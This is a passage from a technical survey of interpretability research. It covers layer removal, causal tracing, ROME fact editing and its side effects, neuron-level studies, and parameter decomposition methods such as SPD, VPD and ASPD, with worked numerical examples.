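Removing a layer may do little harm even if no other layer takes over its work, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and some add little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that nearly all layers seemed to matter for the current token, but that layers in the second half depended very little on each other's calculations. Removing one of these layers therefore needn't disrupt the others much. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar underuse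 of depth in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, although it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

Layers that can be removed without lowering a model's MMLU score still affect its performance on other measures. After the brief retraining, next-token loss rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, with no flat region like the one in the MMLU scores. Removing any layers from Llama 2 70B also lowered its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

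Gromov and colleagues considered whether GSM8K scores fall because the model has to write a long answer, in which small errors build up. They had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU too, and the scores again stayed flat at first. They therefore suggest that early layers store knowledge and deeper layers are needed for reasoning.

Newer results confirm that mathematics suffers early but don't fit such a simple division. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and found that this hurt performance on maths questions over a wider range of depths than on HellaSwag. Removing early layers lowered the maths score by up to 6 percentage points, and removing some middle layers also lowered it.

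In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while the quality of summaries stayed mostly stable. The critical layers differed between models. For arithmetic, they were in the middle of Llama but deeper in Qwen.

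Shrestha and colleagues then looked at what had gone wrong. They gave Llama 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of each answer, so answer length could not explain a drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle. In Qwen, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of programs with unmatched parentheses. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made it keep writing after it had given a valid answer, with no corresponding drop in its test scores.

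Researchers removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained the rest. The model kept nearly 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks where it had to write the answer.

### Patching and removal measure different things

Removing a very important part can also leave a decision unchanged, even when no other part compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which several parts each add a number and the sign of the sum decides the answer.

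In a simple example, two parts each contribute +3 on input A and −1 on input B. The answer is "yes" if their sum is positive and "no" if it is negative.

| Input and change | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | +3 | +3 | +6 | yes |
| B, unchanged | −1 | −1 | −2 | no |
| B, part 1 patched from A | +3 | −1 | +2 | yes |
| A, part 1 patched from B | −1 | +3 | +2 | yes |
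| A, part 1 removed | 0 | +3 | +3 | yes |
| B, part 1 removed | 0 | −1 | −1 | no |

Patching either part 1 or part 2 from A into B flips the answer, but patching either one from B into A changes nothing. Removing either part alone doesn't change the answer on either input. A researcher who only removed parts would therefore call each one dispensable, even though patching from A into B would make each look decisive.

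The two methods disagree because they measure different quantities. Patching part 1 into B changes the sum by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, 3 − (−1) = 4. Removing the part from B takes away its contribution of −1, so the sum rises by only 1. Neither quantity limits the other. A part that contributes −3 on both inputs would have no effect when patched, but removing it would raise B's sum from −2 to +1 and flip the answer.

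Khemais found a milder version of this disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list of pairs. Each question ended with a marker and a symbol. The marker indicated whether the symbol was itself the key to look up or stood for a different key under a fixed code. In one network, patching the output of a single MLP block changed how the network treated the symbol in 17 of 20 test pairs. When Khemais removed the relevant directions from the block's weights, the network still answered 57 percent of the questions correctly.

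These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and a removal that spoils 43 percent of the answers does considerable harm. The algebra doesn't depend on the experiment, but it assumes that the parts contribute independently. In a real transformer, removing an attention head also changes the input to the MLP block that follows.

### The number of combinations

Mueller recommends testing the effect of activating each part as well as removing it. In the bottle example, this means starting with a scene in which nobody throws anything and adding only Suzy's throw. The bottle breaks, so her throw is sufficient, even though removing it from the original scene made no difference. Testing each part both ways only doubles the number of tests, but it misses parts that have an effect only in combination.

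To find parts that can take over each other's work, researchers have to change several parts at once. For two parts, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each one alone. For example, if two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, removing one throw has an effect of 0, because the bottle still breaks. Removing both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Three parts have three interactions between pairs and one among all three, and the number of interactions roughly doubles with each part added.

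Removing a second part can also reverse the effect of removing the first. In another of the small networks, Khemais removed an attention head's contribution, and the network began to decode nearly every symbol. It misread 93 percent of the plain questions but still got 96 percent of the coded ones right. When Khemais also removed the contribution of the MLP block in the same layer, the network decoded almost none of the symbols. It then got 99.7 percent of the plain questions right and misread 97.7 percent of the coded ones.

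The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test easily. But testing pairs is not always enough, as the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show. The name movers and their backups total 11 heads, and GPT-2 small has about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of that size. At a thousand tests per second, testing them all would take roughly 300,000 years. There are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, groups of all sizes, even in this small model from 2019 with whole heads as the units.

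Researchers therefore take shortcuts. One is a greedy search, which removes the part with the largest effect, tests all the remaining parts again, and repeats. Finding a group of 11 heads this way takes only 1,529 tests, but the search has nothing to guide it if the first few removals have no effect. Gong and colleagues' method needs even fewer tests, about two per head, but the researcher must already know the main components.

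Another shortcut is random sampling. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires that the parts it identifies as necessary for a model's output be enough to reproduce that output, no matter which of the other parts remain. The researchers can't check every combination, so they switch off or weaken random selections of the other parts. This may miss a rare combination that changes the output, which is a reason to search deliberately for the combination that changes it most.

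Another approach is to share credit among the parts. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average effect of removing a part, taken over every order in which all the parts could be removed. The two rock throws can be removed in two orders. In each, only the second removal changes the outcome, so Suzy and Billy each get half the credit.

An exact calculation requires testing every possible group, which for GPT-2 small again means 2¹⁴⁴ tests. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of removal orders, but in a random order, the last of four particular neurons is removed, on average, after four fifths of all the neurons are gone. By then the model would presumably have stopped working for other reasons, so the effect of losing the fourth neuron would not show.

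Sharing credit also can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. If Suzy's rock arrives first, removing either throw or both has the same outcome as it does when the rocks hit together, so Billy still gets half the credit even though his rock never touched the bottle.

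## Finding and rewriting a stored fact

Deleting the super weight affects nearly everything Llama-7B writes. A more informative change would replace one answer and leave the rest alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to do this by editing a single matrix. They could make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, and they took this success as evidence that they had found where the model stores its facts. Later experiments cast doubt on that inference by showing that an edit can work in a place where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

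### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng and colleagues decided where to edit using a form of patching they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the lists of numbers for the tokens of "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong.
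3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. All later calculations respond to it.

They repeat the third run for every token and layer, looking for activations that bring "Seattle" back.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. Suppose that restoring some activation raised it to 50 percent. The tracing effect, as a fraction of what the noise destroyed, would be

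(0.500 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. This was surprising because several words of the prompt come after that token. Most of the effect came from the MLP blocks. Restoring their output at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention blocks.

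Meng and colleagues then restored early activations while freezing the MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted state. The early activations lost their effect, so that effect must depend on the MLP blocks that follow. The researchers therefore hypothesized that when the model reaches the end of a name, MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the relevant ones to the end of the prompt.

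### Writing a new answer into one matrix

If the hypothesis is right, changing what one MLP block recalls about the Space Needle should change the answer. Meng and colleagues called their method for doing this Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes the matrix that holds the neurons' outgoing weights, the same type of matrix that contains the super weight in Llama-7B. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input k, called the key, is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. The output W · k, called the value, is what the block adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention heads.)

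The researchers first find the key by running the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "The Space Needle", and averaging the neuron activations at the last token of the name.

Next they need a value that means "is in Paris". Without changing any weights yet, they search for a list of numbers, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" when they substitute it for the block's output. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", measured by KL divergence, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

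The last step is to alter W so that k produces v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The solution has an exact formula:

new W = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − W · k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k).

Here v − W · k is the difference between the output the researchers want and the current one. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from the combinations of neurons that are most common in that text.

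A matrix with two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows how the formula works. It returns any key unchanged, so the key (2, 1) gives (2, 1). Suppose we ignore C and want this key to give (2, 6) instead. The formula adds nothing to the first row and (2, 1) to the second, which becomes (2, 2). The second output for our key is now 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. The key (1, −2), which is at right angles to ours, still gives (1, −2). But the key (1, 1), which is not at right angles to ours, used to give (1, 1) and now gives (1, 4). An edit for one subject can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys.

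"Rank-one" means that every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers. For example, (0, 0) and (2, 1) are both multiples of (2, 1). In GPT-2 XL, the edit can alter all of the roughly 10 million weights in the matrix, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that someone who has only the edited weights can use the rank-one pattern to work out which layer was edited.

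### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert one false statement at a time. They checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning, which here means ordinary further training of one layer on the new statement.

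| Model | New answer preferred (%) | Preferred on paraphrases (%) | Neighbours still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME and fine-tuning could both insert a new answer, but fine-tuning also changed many answers about other subjects. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still mistakenly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

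The edits worked in only one direction. An edit that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which requires a separate edit. This casts some doubt on the idea that the researchers had found *the* stored fact, since to a person the two sentences express the same fact.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. The edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores factual associations.

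### Tracing doesn't predict where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the result also held for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect in some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, could already produce correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit mainly by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

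For many facts, the tracing effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, far from layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. Yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99 percent. They were very slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

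One possible objection is that ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to explain. They averaged above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7 percent may reflect poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

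The tracing effect was most informative when the editing task copied the tracing procedure. In that task, the researchers corrupted the subject with noise and changed the weights until the model gave the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

These results held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a method that locates facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. They cover only short English statements and models that are several generations old.

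### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing address different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies which activations carry information about the answer during a particular run, while editing depends on where someone could change the weights to produce a different answer.

An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. If layer 5 of a model adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 17 adds nothing to the logit of any city, tracing would point to layer 5. But a researcher could also change the model's answer to "Paris" by editing layer 17 so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Paris". This would override the stored fact while leaving layer 5 unchanged.

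So the tracing results and the successful edits at other layers can both be valid, despite the lack of correlation. The experiment refutes the assumption that a successful edit at a layer shows the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows only that the layer can hold the fact. Hase and colleagues explain their results in the same way, saying that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

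But they found this explanation puzzling. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream. Newer work makes the explanation more plausible. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) used patching to look for the smallest sets of layers that could retrieve a fact, such as one about Angela Merkel. Most of the facts had at least one alternative set, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally used. These alternatives resemble the backup heads in GPT-2 small, except that the backups are whole groups of layers.

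Researchers who only want to change a model's answers can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tested edits to moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of a standard software package.

### The neurons behind a fact

These experiments all worked with whole layers or matrices, but facts might still be located in specific neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic switched off individual neurons in open-weight models or moved their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so they consider facts to be spread out but still readable.

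Their method differs from much earlier work by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They interpreted these contributions using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens relies on measuring how small changes at one layer affect later calculations, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, so individual readings may be unreliable.

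One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, because the two prompts are unrelated, but it contributes the same name to both. It does so when its activation is negative, which makes the model add the reverse of the neuron's outgoing weights. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

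This neuron supplies a name that is also part of other facts, and the rest of the network determines when the name is relevant. It would therefore be misleading to call the neuron the place where the model stores the authorship of the Gospel. Switching it off might weaken both answers without changing either.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is relevant to the puzzle that Hase and colleagues left open, because if "Paris" looks much the same in the residual stream at layers 6 and 17, it is less surprising that an edit can insert it at either.

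The need to change many neurons doesn't prove that each one held part of the fact, since self-repair can hide the loss of any one of them. The study also doesn't settle whether neurons are readable in general. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. However, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token.

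Earlier attempts to find a few neurons for each fact have a mixed record. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues used gradients to identify what they called knowledge neurons. When Meng and colleagues tried to edit GPT-2 XL through such neurons, the new answer was more probable than the original in only 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent before any edit. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a small test in which zeroing the neurons chosen by this method raised the probability of the right answer on 17 of 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 percentage points, which suggests that the neurons had mostly been suppressing it. The method also chose many of the same neurons for unrelated facts.

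Different methods for finding the responsible neuron can also give different results. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), an intervention and a ranking based on correlations identified the same neuron in only one of five models.

The best evidence for the role of single neurons links them to people and things rather than to separate facts about them. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one entity across different prompts. Suppressing these neurons made the model lose access to facts about that entity in particular. When the researchers replaced the entity's name with a placeholder, activating the matching neuron, often on its own, let the model recall facts about the entity. The effects were strongest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in other model families.

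These results are compatible with Shone and Dunlap's. A neuron that identifies the subject can affect recall of every fact about it, even though the facts are stored elsewhere. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* calls these neurons "access points".

### What else an edit changes

If facts share neurons, rewriting one fact is likely to affect others. An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France, and a visitor from Seattle needs a plane ticket to see it. ROME's original tests covered paraphrases and neighbouring subjects but few of these implications.

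Later tests have been less favourable. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single edits to Llama 3.1 8B with ROME raised the model's portability, a score for how well it applies the new fact to related questions, from 7.1 to only 17.4. Its locality, a score for how well unrelated knowledge survives, fell from 56.7 to 23.4.

The damage grows when researchers make one edit after another to the same model. The same paper found that performance eventually declined with every parameter-editing method it tested, although some methods lasted longer than others. Editing several facts about one subject seems particularly difficult. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for that case, but the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 percent after 20 edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

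Part of the explanation may be that edits to a matrix add up. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, some much stronger than others, and each ROME edit adds another. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the strongest patterns, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their addition to existing editing methods protects these patterns and preserved much more of the models' general ability, even in tests of up to 20,000 edits, which supports their explanation.

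Another approach is to train the model on new facts instead of editing one matrix. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories that contained the new facts and on questions that required reasoning about them. The researchers added the facts in five batches. Performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not fall. So accumulated edits don't have to ruin a model, but this kind of training doesn't isolate one place in the model, which is what made ROME interesting as an experiment.

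Whether an edit appears harmless depends on what the researcher measures. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing*, made 1,000 successive edits with each of five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Yet every edit still succeeded, and the usual check on unrelated answers showed no damage.

Anand also found damage that MMLU does not detect. The test gave a model a passage that contradicted its stored answer and measured how strongly the model favored that answer over the one in the passage. In an intact model, this preference is much stronger for some answers than for others. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B by a cautious form of fine-tuning, the spread of these preferences had shrunk by 36 percent, even on facts that nobody had edited. The model had become worse at selecting which passages to follow, although its MMLU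 score was unchanged to four decimal places.

A test can also make a change look more thorough than it is, because a model may score lower even though it still contains the knowledge being tested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which train a model to forget hazardous material, appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

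## Splitting the parameters into components

Every matrix is a sum of simple patterns like the one a ROME edit adds. If researchers could find the patterns a model uses, they could remove or alter each one separately. Parameter decomposition is based on this idea, and it treats such patterns, rather than single weights, as the right unit of analysis. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a model's parameters into components that add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

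### A matrix with two parts

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) equals 1.5 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), plus 0.5 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The table shows what the matrix and each of these two components do to three inputs.

| Input | Whole matrix | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
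| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Only the first component acts on (1, 1), and only the second acts on (1, −1), but both calculations use all four entries of the original matrix. If a researcher sets the top-right entry to zero, the output for (1, 1) becomes (2, 3) and the output for (1, −1) becomes (2, −1), so both are wrong. Deleting the second component makes the output for (1, −1) wrong but doesn't change the output for (1, 1).

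Both components are rank-one, like ROME's edits. Each one measures how strongly the input points in one direction, then outputs a fixed list of numbers scaled by that measurement. The first responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. If we apply the two-number rotation from earlier to both the inputs and the outputs, the matrix's rows become (3, 0) and (0, 1). Each component is now a single weight, though it still does the same thing.

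In the last row of the table, both components act on (1, 0). If the model only ever received (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be better to split the matrix by columns, so that each input needed only one component. One component would have rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the other would have rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). The best split therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as its weights.

### Learning which components matter

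Ideally, a single component would hold one piece of knowledge, even if that knowledge involved neurons in many layers. Braun and colleagues give the example "The sky is blue". Deleting the component for this fact should change only the answers that depend on it.

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. It runs the model with only the highest-ranked components and adjusts them until the output matches the original model's. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each component took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input would need, and the gradient estimates can be badly wrong.

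*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, to deal with these problems. SPD splits each matrix separately into rank-one components. It allows more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so that it can represent concepts in superposition.

SPD replaces the gradient estimates with causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for each component on each input. At 0, the component can be fully or partly removed without changing the output, and at 1 it has to stay at full strength. Measuring this for every component and input would take far too long, so SPD trains small additional networks to predict it.

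During training, SPD multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where g is the component's predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component always keeps its full strength. If g is 0, its strength can be anything from zero to full. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the component keeps 70 percent of its strength. The training procedure penalises changes to the model's output, which pushes g up for components that the model needs. It also penalises high values of g, which pushes g down for the rest.

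Removing all the unimportant components completely would be simpler, but a decomposition could pass that test for the wrong reasons. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and component B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the simpler test, even though removing either one alone moves the logit by 5. In a more extreme case, the decomposition could be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works, with a separate component for each prompt that reproduces only the answer to that prompt. Random partial removal guards against both cases, because the components left partly in place would make the output wrong.

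SPD recovered the mechanisms of all the toy networks used to test APD and of two harder ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, extended the approach to a complete small language model. Its method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### Why VPD uses an adversary

Random removal can miss a harmful combination. Suppose that 500 supposedly unimportant components each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Weakening each of the 1,000 by a random amount typically moves the logit by about 0.1, but removing only the 500 that subtract raises it by 5.

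The VPD team found that decompositions trained only on random removals could contain combinations of components whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the values of r to change the output as much as possible. The adversary can weaken or remove only components that the importance network has marked as unimportant.

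*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains in an appendix why an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. In a model with superposition, unused components may each contribute a little noise that normally cancels out, as in the example with 1,000 components. An adversary that keeps only the noise in one direction can change the answer, even though the model wasn't using any of those components. VPD therefore makes the adversary reuse its choices across many texts, which favours removals that do harm generally over ones that exploit the noise in a single text.

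### One small language model in 10,000 pieces

The model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers and 67 million parameters. The team decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 components and used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 components per token, or 2.1 percent of those in use.

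The table shows the model's loss on new text with different sets of components. For comparison, it also shows what share of its original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Components | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82 |
| Unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27 |
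| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

The components don't add up exactly to the original weights. VPD assigns the small difference to a leftover term, which these tests omitted. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats is substantial, since the original model had already reached 2.94 after 12 percent of its training.

The decomposition also did poorly against an adversary. After 20 rounds of adjustment, the adversary had moved the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and after 160 rounds by 25.3 nats. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore ruins the output. The team thinks a better decomposition could resist the adversary for longer, but doesn't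 know how much resistance is enough.

The most novel results concern attention, where one function may involve several heads. In the model's second layer, one query component and one key component, both important on more than 96 percent of tokens, make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the other query components had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the mechanism. The same query component also works with a second key component, which matters on 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, which may help the model close brackets.

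Another query component shows why a high activation doesn't imply importance. It activates strongly on most forms of "to be", but usually matters only after words such as "there" and "it", as in "there is". After "she", the component is still active, but no key matches it, so removing it has little effect.

### Editing with components

If a component has a specific function, changing it should have a specific effect. The team chose a component that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced the list of numbers it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* cites this as evidence that VPD finds "real computational machinery".

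The evidence is modest because the edit replaced the component's output, so it mainly confirms what the component responds to. The team also picked this example because several components seemed to deal only with emoticons. They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model. LoRA trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the edit. When trained on only ten examples, it did better than the edit on nearby text but worse on text in general.

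A later case study at Goodfire used the same decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher trained a single number, the factor that multiplies one component associated with German. Training on as few as four German tokens raised the loss on German to about 10.8 nats, the level of uniform guessing, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats. LoRA needed 32 tokens, but the comparison is unfair to it because VPD had already processed German text when it found the component.

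The researcher had mistakenly set up the training to protect only English. As a side effect, LoRA often badly damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian too, and so did an edit that rescaled 16 components. Most of those components had labels that mentioned foreign languages in general, so the researcher kept only the one whose label mentioned German alone. Rescaling that component barely affected French and Spanish but still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the component wasn't specific to German.

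LoRA confined to the same matrix also damaged French, Spanish and Italian, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the result. The component seems to have a fairly specific function, unlike the super weight in Llama-7B. But this is one example in a very small model, and the study didn't test whether an edit based on activations would work as well.

### Six components or 150

The adversary also casts doubt on a common way of explaining individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 percent. The VPD team searched for the smallest set of components that could make this prediction with all the others removed. Six were enough, and with only those six the probability rose to 89.5 percent. They seemed to give a simple explanation, with one route carrying the princess's gender forward and another starting from the verb.

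When an adversary chose how much of each of the other components to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05 percent. The team then repeated the search, requiring the selected components to withstand an adversary. This search kept 150 components, but an adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3 percent. The team's explanation is that the six components promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words, so removing those parts hides the problem.

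The team believes that many published subnetworks have the same fault, because researchers usually find them by removing parts of the model without an adversary. Drori searched for circuits and found one for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to learn, which fits with the finding.

An adversary that works on a single prompt might exploit harmless noise, so its success could exaggerate the problem. Another of the team's experiments avoids this. Given "< u , v", the intact model predicts ">" with a probability of 54.7 percent. When the team removed the components that write the second layer's attention output at "v", the probability fell to 1.5 percent. They then removed the same kind of components from a reduced model containing only the 158 components selected for this prediction. The probability of ">" stayed near 100 percent, so the reduced model could make the prediction without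 a step on which the intact model depends heavily.

### Larger models

The team behind VPD described it at release as more or less ready for models that people care about, but later tests by another group were less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three pretrained models. They then showed a language model four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The language model was right 22 percent of the time for VPD's components in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, and 57 percent of the time for components found by Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD.

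ASPD (Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition) links each weight component to a concept in the model's activations. It learns a set of numbers, most of them zero at any given token, that both describe the residual stream and switch the components on and off. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD relies on the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

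This gives ASPD a clearer training signal, but it drops two of VPD's requirements: that the components add up to the original weights, and that they withstand the removal of arbitrary combinations. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and found that they had mixed or negative effects on the scores they used. But those scores mostly measure whether a component is active on similar passages, not whether it faithfully describes the model's calculations.

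An editing test gives some causal evidence. Cao and colleagues removed the components most closely linked to a chosen concept in Qwen-3-8B and measured the ratio of the change in that concept to the change in others. This ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components. For VPD, it was 0.9 times as high, no better than random.

VPD may have been at a disadvantage, since Cao and colleagues ran it themselves and its developers warn that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model. ASPD's advantage over other methods is also uncertain. A version of the transcoder, an older method that learns a substitute for part of a model using units that are rarely active, scored 60 percent on the odd-one-out test in Qwen-3-8B, slightly more than ASPD. GPT-2 small is the only model in which Cao and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices.

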